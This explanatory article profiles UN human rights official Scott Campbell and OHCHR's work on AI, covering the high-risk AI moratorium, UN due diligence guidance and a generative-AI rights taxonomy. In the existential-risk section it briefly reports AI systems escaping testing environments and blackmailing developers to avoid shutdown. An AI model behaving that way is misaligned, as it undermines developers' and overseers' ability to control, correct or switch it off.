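# Scott Campbell on AI and human rights at the UN human rights office

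## Scott Campbell's career and the UN human rights framework

Scott P. Campbell is a human rights official with US and Irish nationality who has led the digital technology work of the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), part of the UN Secretariat. Artificial intelligence has become a large part of that work. OHCHR has called for a moratorium on high-risk AI systems, written guidance for technology companies and the UN's own agencies, and sought an advisory role in the UN's new arrangements for governing digital technology. It applies what it calls a human rights-based approach to this work, asking whose internationally recognised rights a technology affects, who has duties towards those people, and how they can obtain a remedy.

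Before turning to technology, Campbell spent most of his career working on abuses by soldiers and police, much of it in Central Africa, where he lived for 11 years. According to a biography from Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, he was a Peace Corps volunteer in the Central African Republic from 1987 to 1989 and then worked for non-governmental organisations over two decades, including Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Law Group, later called Global Rights. He holds master's degrees in international affairs and public health from Columbia University.

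In 1997 Human Rights Watch sent Campbell to the Democratic Republic of Congo, formerly Zaire, to investigate rumours that troops had massacred Rwandan refugees. He travelled alone to an 80-kilometre stretch of road, where villagers told him that the forces of the new president, Laurent Kabila, and their Rwandan allies had killed perhaps hundreds of civilians who were too weak to flee. He photographed the graves. Each night he typed his notes into an encrypted file and burned the paper so that nobody could trace the witnesses.

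From 2011 to 2014, Campbell was the High Commissioner's representative in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In that post he also directed the UN Joint Human Rights Office, which combines OHCHR's country office with the human rights division of MONUSCO, the UN peacekeeping mission there.

### Operation Likofi and the expulsion

On 15 November 2013 Congo's interior minister announced Operation Likofi ("punch" in Lingala), a police campaign against Kinshasa's street gangs. Campbell's office began investigating almost immediately. Its officers interviewed more than 70 witnesses and victims, as well as hospital staff, police and local organisations, and counted only cases that several sources corroborated. The office published its findings on 15 October 2014 in the *Report of the United Nations Joint Human Rights Office on Human Rights Violations*. It confirmed 41 victims. Police had summarily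 executed nine, including one minor, and forcibly disappeared 32, including three minors. In an enforced disappearance, state agents or people acting with their consent seize someone and then deny holding the person or conceal what happened.

The nine confirmed executions all involved firearms and took place between 19 and 27 November 2013. In most of the disappearances, masked police in jeeps without number plates took the victims from their homes at night. The investigators also reported an account of strangling and hanging at a police station during the operation's second phase, but it came from unnamed "credible sources" and matches none of the nine confirmed cases. They believed the true total could be much higher. Guards had repeatedly turned them away from the morgue of Kinshasa's general hospital, and many relatives were too frightened to talk. By publication, the investigators knew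 of one conviction, that of a police superintendent sentenced to ten years for abduction, arbitrary arrest and forgery.

The UN had shared the report with the interior and justice ministers on 18 August, nearly two months before publication, and printed the interior minister's reply as an annex. On 16 October, the day after publication, the interior minister, Richard Muyej, declared Campbell persona non grata. DW's *DR Congo expels top UN official* (2014) quotes Muyej accusing the UN of working "in a partial and partisan manner" to discredit the police and calling the list of cases "only a litany of presumptions". The foreign ministry confirmed the decision on 17 October, although Martin Kobler, the head of MONUSCO, had tried to talk the government out of it. Campbell had 48 hours to leave and declined to comment. He flew out the same day on a holiday that, according to the UN News Service's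 *DR Congo* (2014), he had planned long before.

Campbell's superiors defended him publicly. In a statement that MONUSCO (2014) released on 18 October, Kobler expressed full confidence in Campbell and took "full responsibility" for the report's conclusions and recommendations. The next day the High Commissioner, Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, condemned the expulsion, disclosed that two other members of the team had received serious threats, and told the government to investigate the findings instead of punishing Campbell, who had led the research. Amnesty International's *DRC* (2014) added that the Security Council, in resolution 1856, had authorised the mission to investigate violations and publish its findings. The government does not seem to have changed its position. In July 2015 the High Commissioner still expressed deep regret at the expulsion in OHCHR's *Situation of human rights … in the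 Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2015).

Muyej's complaint about presumptions has some basis. The investigators confirmed the violations but wrote that police had "allegedly" committed them, and they relied on unnamed sources for their account of who gave the orders. The charge of bias is harder to sustain. Muyej had conceded in February 2014 that the operation had not gone smoothly, though he blamed criminals posing as police. The national police commissioner had opened an inquiry in August. Human Rights Watch investigated separately between November 2013 and November 2014, interviewing 107 people, including police officers from the operation. It reported 51 people executed and 33 disappeared, higher figures than the UN's, according to Euronews' *Rights group reports police 'abuses' in DR Congo* (2014).

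### Silicon Valley and after

Campbell has also been chief of OHCHR's Africa section in Geneva, responsible for its field presences in West and Central Africa. Neither the Constellation Research biography nor the OECD's profile, *Scott Campbell*, gives dates for that post. By 2018 he was in California.

Most of what is publicly known about the California assignment comes from a 2018 Fox News article that is openly hostile to Zeid and his office. An OHCHR spokesperson told Fox News that the San Francisco operation was "one staff member on temporary assignment" who dealt with technology companies. The spokesperson did not name the person, but Campbell's LinkedIn page listed him in Silicon Valley at the time, and the Constellation Research biography describes him as leading OHCHR's technology work there.

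Fox News had also obtained an internal draft plan from March 2018 for a larger operation, with a full representative, technical posts and local support staff, at a cost of $1.2 million to $1.5 million over three years. The drafters hoped that foundations and wealthy individuals would fund it. They wanted to persuade companies to prevent harm from their products, and to make the industry's tools available for UN human rights investigations. In a comment on the draft, Campbell advised keeping the office's profile "fairly low" to avoid "unnecessary attention to political/legal issues", and suggested raising the matter with the High Commissioner. The Fox News report is the only source here for the plan, its cost and the comment.

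The same is true of the dispute over OHCHR's Washington post, which probably explains the comment. OHCHR had installed one official in Washington by June 2016. That November, according to Fox News, the UN's budget advisory committee told Zeid that the New York office could do the liaison work he wanted from Washington. In December 2017 the General Assembly indefinitely postponed the wider restructuring that included the Washington post. OHCHR could point to an October 2015 letter in which the US ambassador in Geneva welcomed the idea and said he believed it needed no new American permission. But the UN's member states had not agreed to the expansion, and the host country's consent could not substitute for theirs. A single temporary posting in California was easier to defend than a second office would have been.

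The post continued after Campbell left it. Constellation Research (2018) still listed him as a Senior Human Rights Officer on the programme of an event on 10 December 2018. By 2023 OHCHR listed him as its contact in Geneva and his colleague Stephanie Seale as its contact in the Bay Area. In July 2024 he presented the office's mapping report on digital technology to the Human Rights Council, again as Senior Human Rights Officer, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report* (2024). The UN Global Compact's speaker page from the same year, *Scott Campbell*, also gives his titles as Tech and Human Rights Team Leader and Senior Human Rights and Technology Officer.

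Campbell's most senior title dates from 13 December 2024, when he signed for the office as "Chief, Technology and Human Rights Section" in OHCHR's *Submissions from entities in the United Nations system* (2024), a contribution to a review of two decades of UN work on the information society. It is unclear whether he still held the post in 2026. An OHCHR vacancy notice online that August mentions the chief of a Digital Tech and Human Rights Section but does not give a name. The High Commissioner spoke for the office when it made news on AI in September, as in Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026).

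### Institutions, treaties and principles

OHCHR is separate from the Human Rights Council, though newspapers often confuse them. The Council consists of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, whose diplomats debate, vote on resolutions and ask for reports. OHCHR consists of civil servants who work for the High Commissioner. It writes studies that the Council requests. The Council requested one on technology companies in resolution 47/23, and OHCHR produced *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022). A government can be on bad terms with one body but not the other. The United States announced in June 2018 that it was leaving the Council, but its State Department still told Fox News that it had "a very strong relationship" with OHCHR. The office also provides the secretariat for two sets of independent experts: those whom the Council appoints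 to examine a theme or a country, and the committees that monitor each human rights treaty.

The treaties are the binding part of the system. A state that ratifies the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for instance, takes on legal duties concerning rights such as life, liberty, privacy and expression. It may enter reservations, which exclude or narrow particular duties. The United States has done so, which matters because many of the large AI companies are American.

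Companies are not parties to these treaties. The main text for them is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuses by business, companies should respect human rights even where local law does not require it, and victims need access to a remedy. The principles create no new legal obligations, and no court enforces them. *Big Tech Companies' Obligations under International Human Rights Law* (Shany, 2025) describes a "problem of fit" between human rights law and the digital world, and examines three attempts to solve it by extending that law to the largest technology companies.

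After meeting executives from Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce in 2019, Michelle Bachelet, who followed Zeid as High Commissioner, explained why human rights law is useful even though many companies have adopted ethical codes for AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights urges states to adopt "smart mix"* (2019) reports her argument that governments worldwide have already endorsed the human rights framework, whereas ethics "vary significantly across different countries and cultures" and are easier to misuse or ignore. On the same visit she announced the project that became B-Tech, OHCHR's programme for applying the Guiding Principles to technology firms. Her argument is strongest against companies that write their own rules, and is less useful for settling disputes among governments that have endorsed the same right but interpret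 it differently.

The Guiding Principles mainly call for companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for harm to people's rights. Unlike ordinary corporate due diligence, which covers risks to the company, it covers risks to everyone else. For example, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants would check before the sale whether the software rejects some groups unfairly, and fix or withhold it if so. The firm would keep checking once employers were using the software, and report publicly on what it found and did. A human rights impact assessment, which studies one system or project, is a single step in that process.

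The UN also applies a Human Rights Due Diligence Policy to itself. In the Likofi report, Campbell's office asked the UN and other donors to follow that policy and support only Congolese units with no record of serious violations.

### When a state may restrict a right

Human rights law allows no exceptions to a few rights, such as freedom from torture, but it allows restrictions on most of the rights that AI affects, including privacy and expression. The standard test for a restriction has four parts, and a restriction that fails any of them is a violation. It must be based on a law that is public and clear enough for people to foresee its effect (legality). It must serve a purpose that human rights law accepts, such as public safety or the rights of others (legitimate aim). There must be no less intrusive way to achieve that purpose (necessity), and the harm to the right must not outweigh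 the benefit (proportionality).

For example, on 20 January 2015, three months after Campbell's expulsion, Congo's government cut off text messages, the internet and social media during protests over an electoral law. It did not restore all of them until early March. OHCHR reported that the purpose was to stop people organising further demonstrations. That is hard to defend as a legitimate aim, because peaceful assembly is itself a protected right. Even if the authorities had feared violence, they would have had to explain why nothing less than cutting off communications for millions of people for weeks would prevent it.

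According to the December 2024 submission in Campbell's name, such shutdowns "almost always" fail to meet standards of legality, necessity, proportionality, transparency and accountability. A closely related standard applies to police use of force. The Likofi investigators cited a 2011 Congolese law that permits force only where it is absolutely necessary, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate.

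### Whose views are these?

Human Rights Watch named Campbell as the writer of its 1997 report on Congo. The UN's Likofi report has no named author, and it is not known who drafted which paragraph. Zeid said Campbell led the team that researched and produced it. Kobler took responsibility for its conclusions, but the Congolese government punished Campbell as if the work were his alone.

The same difficulty affects nearly everything OHCHR has published on AI. Its reports go out in the name of the office or the High Commissioner, and several people may have worked on any of them. Tim Engelhardt, a human rights officer, also covers AI, surveillance and free expression online, according to *Tim Engelhardt*, a profile from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. According to the section's 2026 vacancy notice, officers prepare parts of reports and must support the group's final decision even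 when it "may not entirely reflect own position". A head of section can therefore endorse a text he would have written differently. Campbell presented a report to the Council in 2024, but that does not make him its author.

Campbell has made few statements of his own about technology, and his 2018 remark about keeping a low profile concerns office politics more than policy. The December 2024 submission is better evidence of his views because it names him as the respondent, but he was filling in a form on OHCHR's behalf, and much of it lists the office's past work. The unsigned reports are evidence of the institution's views. They show what Campbell's section worked on and had to defend in public, but his personal opinion of any given recommendation in them can only be inferred.

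## The UN human rights office's call to halt high-risk AI

In September 2021 OHCHR called on governments to suspend the sale and use of AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. It made the call in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report the Human Rights Council had requested. Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, had used a narrower June 2020 report on technology and protests to seek a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful demonstrations, according to UN News' *Digital tools being used to track people as never before*.

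### From data collection to harm

OHCHR's argument begins with data, which most AI systems need in large amounts. This gives companies and governments a reason to collect as much as they can and keep it. Data brokers merge records from different sources and pass them on, largely out of public view. Merging records can identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Stored records also go out of date, and an old mistake can carry over into new decisions.

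AI systems can then use the data to estimate things a person never disclosed, such as a health condition or political leaning, and to predict what that person will do next. The results are probabilities, but officials and employers may treat them as facts, sometimes with no human making the decision. Even a small error rate can harm many people when one system is used to assess millions. Some tools do not work. OHCHR cites an analysis of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its risks, none of which was fit for clinical use.

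The errors are hard to correct because governments and companies keep their systems secret, and because some machine-learning models find patterns that nobody can fully explain. Someone who loses a benefit may never learn that software played a part, and will struggle to challenge the decision without being told the reason for it.

OHCHR examines these problems in policing, public services, employment and online content. Police forecasting software learns from arrest records and crime statistics. If officers have concentrated on one minority for years, the records will reflect that, and the software is likely to direct them back to the same people. OHCHR argues that a prediction alone should not count as reasonable suspicion. It also doubts that software can read emotions from faces, because researchers have found only a weak association between expressions and feelings.

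Its main example from public services is a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which let authorities pool data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. They aimed it at low-income and minority neighbourhoods. A court banned it for infringing the right to privacy.

A hiring algorithm that learns from a company's past preference for white, middle-aged men will mark down equally qualified women and people of colour. During the pandemic, employers used software to monitor employees at home, and someone who needs the job may have little choice but to accept the monitoring. Online platforms profile their users to decide what to show them. OHCHR adds that recommendation systems have suggested perpetrators of violence to survivors as possible friends, though it cites no source for this.

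These examples show that the harms occur, but not how often. OHCHR drew mainly on submissions and other people's research, and did not try to measure the benefits a government would have to weigh against the harms. The Dutch case is the strongest evidence because a court had examined the system and ruled on it.

### A ban and two moratoriums

OHCHR wants states to ban any AI application that cannot comply with human rights law. Its two examples are social scoring, in which a government rates individuals, and systems that sort people into groups on prohibited grounds such as race. The ban would be permanent because no safeguard could make these uses acceptable.

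OHCHR proposes a moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems that safeguards might make acceptable. Its formal recommendation would end the moratorium once "adequate safeguards" are in place. Earlier in the same report, however, OHCHR says moratoriums on potentially high-risk technology should last until its use "cannot violate human rights". Hardly any technology could meet that standard, and even an ordinary camera would fail it. A government trying to comply would not know which of the two standards applied.

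Remote biometric recognition has a moratorium of its own. The term means identifying people at a distance by features such as face, voice or gait. OHCHR would suspend its use in public spaces "at least until" the authorities can show that they comply with privacy and data protection standards, and that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. They would also have to meet five conditions from the 2020 protest report:

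- human rights due diligence before deployment and for as long as the system runs;
- independent oversight, possibly including prior authorisation of each use;
- strict privacy and data protection laws;
- openness about how the authorities use the technology, who supplies it and how accurate it is;
- due diligence by the companies that supply or operate it.

The 2021 moratorium was broader than the 2020 one, covering all public spaces and all forms of remote biometric recognition. But the 2020 report also recommended that states never use facial recognition to identify people taking part peacefully in an assembly. Under that recommendation, a police force that met every condition for lifting the moratorium still should not use the technology to identify peaceful protesters.

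### Live facial recognition at a demonstration

Suppose police want to scan a march with live facial recognition, which compares each face on camera with a list of wanted people. They would have to satisfy all four parts of the test for restricting a right. A general power to keep order would be too vague to meet the legality requirement. The aim would have to be legitimate, such as finding a man wanted for a violent attack, and not compiling a list of the government's critics. To show necessity, the police would have to explain why a less invasive method, such as sending officers who know the suspect, would not work as well.

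Proportionality is the hardest requirement to meet. To find one suspect, the cameras must process the face of everyone who passes, and some people will stay at home if they expect the police to identify them. OHCHR also expects a state to review its existing surveillance powers before adding new ones.

Errors make the harm worse. In a hypothetical march of 50,000 people, 10 are on the watchlist. The system recognises 9 of those 10 and wrongly matches 1 in every 1,000 of the other marchers.

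- False alerts: 49,990 × 0.001 ≈ 50
- Correct alerts: 9
- Share of alerts that are correct: 9 ÷ 59 ≈ 15%

About 85% of the alerts would therefore point police towards an innocent person, even though the system ignores 99.9% of innocent people. If the error rate were a tenth as high, there would be 5 false alerts and 9 correct ones, so more than a third would still be wrong.

An average error rate can also hide discrimination. Suppose that 10,000 of the marchers belong to a minority, and that the system misidentifies 3 in 1,000 of them but only 1 in 2,000 of the other 40,000 marchers. The total is still 50 false alerts, but 30 of them involve the minority, who make up a fifth of the crowd.

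Better software can reduce these numbers, and OHCHR acknowledged in 2020 that accuracy had improved remarkably. But greater accuracy would not remove the privacy objection, because a system that never made a mistake would let the police name everyone on the march whose face was in their database.

### The case against a halt

Facial recognition can also help police find a missing child, or a suspect on the way to attack a crowd. A moratorium would take away those chances, and OHCHR does not estimate how much would be lost. It reasons that authorities who want the suspension to end should have to prove that the technology is accurate and that their safeguards work. This is persuasive for scanning a protest, but less so for a brief, court-approved search for a kidnapped child at a railway station, which the moratorium would also prevent.

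OHCHR also fails to define "high risk". It names law enforcement, national security, criminal justice, social protection, employment, health care, education and finance as priorities, but the risks within each vary widely. Health care, for example, includes both software that schedules hospital cleaners and software that ranks patients for a transplant. OHCHR says rules should fit each sector and become stricter as the risk rises. Leaving the details to legislators in very different legal systems is reasonable, but it would allow a government to endorse the moratorium while applying it to almost no AI.

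OHCHR cannot enforce its recommendations either. It can point out that the recommendations interpret binding treaty duties, such as the duty to protect privacy. Otherwise its influence depends on resolutions and national laws.

Campbell's documented link to the 2021 report is a December 2024 submission, made in his name for OHCHR, that describes the report's influence. It lists the report among the office's "key products" on privacy and says that recommendations from the 2020 and 2021 reports "were integrated into resolutions" of the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly. The submission does not identify those recommendations, mention a moratorium or name the writers of either report. OHCHR (2020) listed two other officials, Peggy Hicks and Mona Rishmawi, as the speakers at the press launch of the 2020 report.

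In resolution 48/4, from the session that received the 2021 report, the UN Human Rights Council accepted much of OHCHR's analysis but did not adopt its call to halt high-risk AI. The resolution welcomed OHCHR's work on privacy and noted its reports "with interest". The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network that campaigns on digital rights, was pleased that the resolution recognised the risk of racial discrimination from AI and biometric technology. But it urged the Council to support a moratorium on private surveillance technology and a ban on technologies that cannot comply with human rights law.

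### Limits in European law

The European Union has gone further than the Council by passing a binding law. OHCHR's 2021 report welcomed efforts to limit live biometric recognition and cited the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act. The Act became law in 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. It bans police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious offences. Even then, national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance.

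The Act is stricter than OHCHR's proposed moratorium because its ban has no end date, but the moratorium has no exceptions. Under the Act, police with the necessary approval could scan a demonstration for one suspect, and the cameras would still process every marcher's face. The ban also does not cover searches of recorded footage or uses outside law enforcement. The Act broadly matches what OHCHR wanted on social scoring, but it restricts emotion recognition mainly in workplaces and schools and does not ban it in police interrogations, a use OHCHR had warned about.

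The digital rights organisation Access Now objected in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* that the Act fails to ban the most dangerous uses and exempts police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. In 2025, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, found a similar problem worldwide. The group said in a statement carried by ReliefWeb that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding law, but that "the exceptions are broad". In its report to the UN Human Rights Council, it called the uptake of AI by states and businesses "rapid, mainly unregulated".

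### From due diligence to red lines

In 2026 OHCHR submitted a report on AI and states' duties to the Council's 62nd session. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office wants states to apply human rights due diligence from a system's design to its purchase, sale and operation, especially for high-risk public and military uses. The attention to military uses goes further than the 2021 report, which discussed police and security agencies but said little about armed forces. OHCHR had already argued in 2021 that states and companies should abandon a use of AI if due diligence shows no meaningful way to reduce its harm.

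The 2021 report was mostly about what governments and companies do to people with AI. Volker Türk, who became High Commissioner in 2022, was also worried about systems that act against their developers' wishes. In *HRC63*, his speech opening the Council's session on 7 September, Türk (2026) shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", and called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off.

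Türk asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, but did not specify what they should be. He also called for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. "Existential risk" usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, but Türk's office seems to have meant something broader. Reuters journalist Emma Farge reported in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* that the office included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems among the risks.

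Türk was more specific in an open letter a week later. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient". He urged governments that host frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, to require reports of serious incidents, verify what the systems can do and make human rights due diligence mandatory. He welcomed a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to pace AI development so that safeguards could catch up. But he did not want companies to decide alone, and wrote that the world was "almost entirely reliant on a small number of powerful companies", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

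Neither the speech nor these accounts of the letter mention a moratorium. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

When a company builds a dangerous model, human rights law applies mainly through the state's duty to protect people from harm by others. The test for restricting rights is of little use in this case because the company is not a state limiting a right. OHCHR relied on the duty to protect in 2021 when it asked states to regulate private companies' use of data, and the same reasoning extends to the right to life.

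### The dispute over existential risk

Some human rights campaigners distrust warnings about existential risk. In its 2024 essay, published two years before Türk's speech, Access Now criticised the growing influence of groups aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Access Now called their approach "radically utilitarian" and incompatible with human rights.

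A utilitarian, who weighs only total benefits and harms, might support reading everyone's chatbot conversations to catch a would-be bioterrorist if it slightly reduced the chance of extinction. Under human rights law, the state would first have to show that such monitoring was necessary and proportionate. OHCHR has already concluded that indiscriminate retention of communications data fails the proportionality test. Concern about extinction can also rest on human rights. Türk bases his own warning on them, including the rights to life and health.

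Access Now also objects that "science fiction risks that will never materialize" distract regulators from surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and online abuse. It argues that this distraction suits companies that would rather avoid strong regulation.

Campaigners for limits on dangerous AI have since warned of both catastrophe and human rights abuses. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) describes an open letter that warned of engineered pandemics and "systematic human rights violations". The organisers' examples of possible bans included AI control of nuclear arsenals, mass surveillance and social scoring. The letter weakens the claim that attention to catastrophe must come at the expense of rights, though it was not a reply to Access Now. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, have likewise argued that AI safety must cover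 social, political and economic effects. The signatories of their declaration include Mary Robinson, a former High Commissioner, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about catastrophic risk.

Access Now's prediction that the risks would never materialise looks weaker than it did in 2024. By the time of Türk's letter, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, as Global Issues noted. Those incidents were far from causing extinction, but they were actual cases of losing control over a model. The worry about distraction is harder to dismiss, because the Reuters headline was about existential risk even though Türk's speech also raised AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

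## Human rights checks on generative AI and on the UN's own technology

OHCHR also calls for due diligence by the UN itself, which uses digital technology in work ranging from peace and security to recruitment. In 2020 the Secretary-General asked OHCHR to write guidance on checking those uses for harm to human rights, and Campbell led the drafting. OHCHR's B-Tech Project for technology companies has separately catalogued the rights at risk from generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code).

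### Drafting rules for the UN

In October 2023, Campbell reported on the guidance by video link at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy held that year in Kyoto. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2023) is one of the few records of him speaking publicly about technology. It misattributes part of Peggy Hicks's introduction to him, including her description of him as the official "who leads on this process."

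Campbell called the drafting "quite lengthy". His team had consulted UN bodies, governments, technology companies and civil society groups over several rounds, and Access Now had helped organise public events. In July the team sent a fourth draft to a working group of UN agencies. By October the team was settling the remaining details before the Secretary-General's Executive Committee considered the text. Campbell thought the process useful in itself because it had let OHCHR discuss human rights with UN bodies that knew little about them.

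The technology guidance was delayed partly because officials were studying whether to widen the UN's binding Human Rights Due Diligence Policy. That policy, which dates from 2011 and which Campbell's office invoked in the Likofi report, covers only UN support to non-UN security forces. Campbell explained that the guidance, which is not binding, "should of course align with that broader policy" and so had to wait for its outline. According to the IGF's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2022), a speaker expected the Executive Committee to take up the wider policy in the first quarter of 2023. The committee agreed on the outline that June.

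Avoiding two contradictory sets of rules was sensible, but agencies kept introducing technology in the meantime. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now told the Kyoto session that the guidance was "a bit overdue".

### How the checks work

The fourth draft, OHCHR's *UN Secretary-General's Guidance on Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2023), explains the method in detail. Catie Shavin, a specialist who worked on it with Campbell's team, expected the next version to be very similar. *Human rights due diligence*, by the refugee agency UNHCR, summarises the guidance with the same five components: embed, identify and assess, take action, track, and communicate.

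If an agency wanted to register the refugees in a camp by fingerprint, it would embed due diligence by first deciding who is responsible for the checks. It would then look for possible harm at every stage, from the design and purchase of the scanners to their disposal, and consult the refugees. The checks in the final guidance still cover this whole life cycle, according to OHCHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2025).

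If the agency cannot deal with every risk at once, it should start with the most severe. The draft measures severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether delay would make it harder to put right. Likelihood matters only in choosing between equally severe risks. A leak of refugees' fingerprints to the government they fled would therefore rank high even if it were unlikely, because people cannot change their fingerprints as they can a password.

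The agency's next step depends on its part in the harm. If it exposes the data through poor security, it causes the harm and should fix the security. If it gives biometric equipment to police who use it to persecute human rights defenders, it contributes to the harm. It should stop supplying the equipment, press the police to stop the persecution, and consider helping the victims obtain a remedy. If the scanners were made with forced labour, the agency is only linked to the harm, but it should still press the manufacturer to act and consider ending the contract if that fails. An agency that ignores such a link may eventually become a contributor to the harm.

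Finally, the agency should track whether its measures work and tell people what it has done. The draft also encourages agencies to discuss "red lines", meaning technologies too dangerous to use. But where no action can address a harm, the agency need only "consider not proceeding". This is weaker than OHCHR's 2021 request that states and companies abandon such uses.

After the fourth draft, the wording became stronger in some places and weaker in others. UNHCR's summary adds attention to gender and inclusion, which UN bodies had requested. But under the draft, engagement with stakeholders should inform the checks, while the summary refers to "efforts to identify and engage" them. The summary also calls for redress only "where applicable". Both versions leave formal reporting optional.

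### Objections in Kyoto

Fatafta welcomed the guidance but objected that agencies would be assessing themselves. She had seen companies go ahead with plainly risky projects and tell critics to trust an assessment they had not published. She wanted independent assessments and said transparency should not be optional.

She also doubted that agencies would follow the guidance under pressure. In an emergency, staff have to register people quickly, companies are eager to sell them tools, and field offices do not always follow headquarters' rules. UNHCR had already collected biometric data from millions of refugees, which made the system hard to challenge. An audience member, Boshree Badi, argued that the reduction in fraud was too small to justify the risk to refugees, though she gave no figures. Fatafta also complained that agencies would not explain how they chose suppliers, and named the data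 analytics company Palantir as an example.

Nicholas Oakeshott of UNHCR replied that the agency's digital strategy set out what UNHCR wanted technology to do. He did not address the claim about fraud. On independence, he said that the UN's existing audit function could check compliance with the wider binding policy once the UN adopted it. He added that outside experts already helped with some data protection assessments. He was undecided about whether independent bodies should audit the technology guidance. Ana Cristina Ruelas of UNESCO asked who would choose the assessors when an agency's member states disagree.

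Quintin Chou-Lambert, from the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, said that each agency would probably have to write the principles into its own purchasing procedures to guarantee results. Hicks promised that the working group would consider the criticisms. She also acknowledged that agencies often cannot fund digital projects without corporate partners. An agency in that position has less power to demand openness from a supplier.

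These replies did not solve the problem of independence. Oakeshott relied on audits under a policy the UN had not yet adopted, and an agency could follow the technology guidance without publishing a full assessment.

### Generative AI and ten rights

B-Tech wrote its *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* to accompany a foundational paper on how companies should apply the Guiding Principles to generative AI. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the work covers suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, companies involved in a system's life cycle, and those that use or operate it.

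The taxonomy's central claim is that the most serious harms generative AI does to people are harms to rights that states have already recognised. B-Tech groups the risks under ten headings:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm;
- equality before the law and protection against discrimination;
- the right to own property;
- privacy;
- freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion;
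- freedom of expression and access to information;
- the right to take part in public affairs;
- the right to work and to gain a living;
- the rights of the child;
- rights to culture, art and science.

A company using the taxonomy would connect something its system does with a right and with the people likely to suffer. For example, a company that trains an image generator on artists' work without permission may harm the artists' property rights and their ability to earn a living.

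OHCHR's December 2024 submission, in Campbell's name, lists the taxonomy and describes B-Tech as "a leader in providing extensive guidance". This is evidence that his section promoted the taxonomy, but not that he wrote it.

### A sexual deepfake

Suppose a man uses an app to turn a photograph of a colleague into a realistic nude image of her, then posts it online. He has violated her privacy and may have caused her serious psychological harm. If she leaves social media or gives up a public role as a result, he has also damaged her freedom of expression or participation in public affairs. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women, so discrimination is relevant too. If she were 15, the rights of the child would also apply.

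The man is directly responsible, but the companies also have duties. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a guide from the sustainable business consultancy BSR, explains that under the Guiding Principles a company's response depends on its connection to the harm and its leverage over those involved. To address misuse by customers, B-Tech advises companies to take all reasonable steps when designing, promoting, selling and licensing a product, according to a summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*.

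For the developer of the underlying model, this would mean testing before release whether the model can undress a real person, and training it to refuse. The developer could also ban such uses in its licence and cut off customers who break the terms. It loses most of that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that let others run the model themselves, so it would need to be more cautious before release.

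The company that runs the app is closer to the harm. If it advertises an "undressing" feature, it contributes to the abuse and should remove the feature. A general photo editor with serious safeguards might only be linked to the harm, but it should still block further attempts and give victims a quick way to report them. The state must protect the woman from the man and the companies. It needs laws against making and sharing such images, police and courts that enforce those laws, and rules that make companies test their products.

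Her remedy should start with the removal of the image and any copies. It could also include compensation, an apology and changes to the app. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should help remedy it, but one that is only linked to the harm does not have to. If the man is anonymous and the app has shut down, the developer may be the only company left with money, yet owe her nothing. The state would then have to provide any remedy she gets.

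### What the taxonomy leaves out

The taxonomy's main advantage is that it treats a deepfake as a violation of someone's rights, which gives the victim a claim and raises the question of who must answer it. A company reading an ordinary list of AI harms might learn only to watch for deepfakes.

The central claim is less impressive than it sounds, because the ten headings are broad enough to cover almost any serious injury to an individual. They are less suited to gradual changes across society. The right to work is on B-Tech's list, for example, but if thousands of employers each hire slightly fewer beginners, it is hard to say which of them has violated it. In June 2025 Richard Ringfield of BSR questioned whether an approach centred on individual rights could capture AI's largest effects, according to the machine-written session report in Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights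 in AI Risk Management* (2025).

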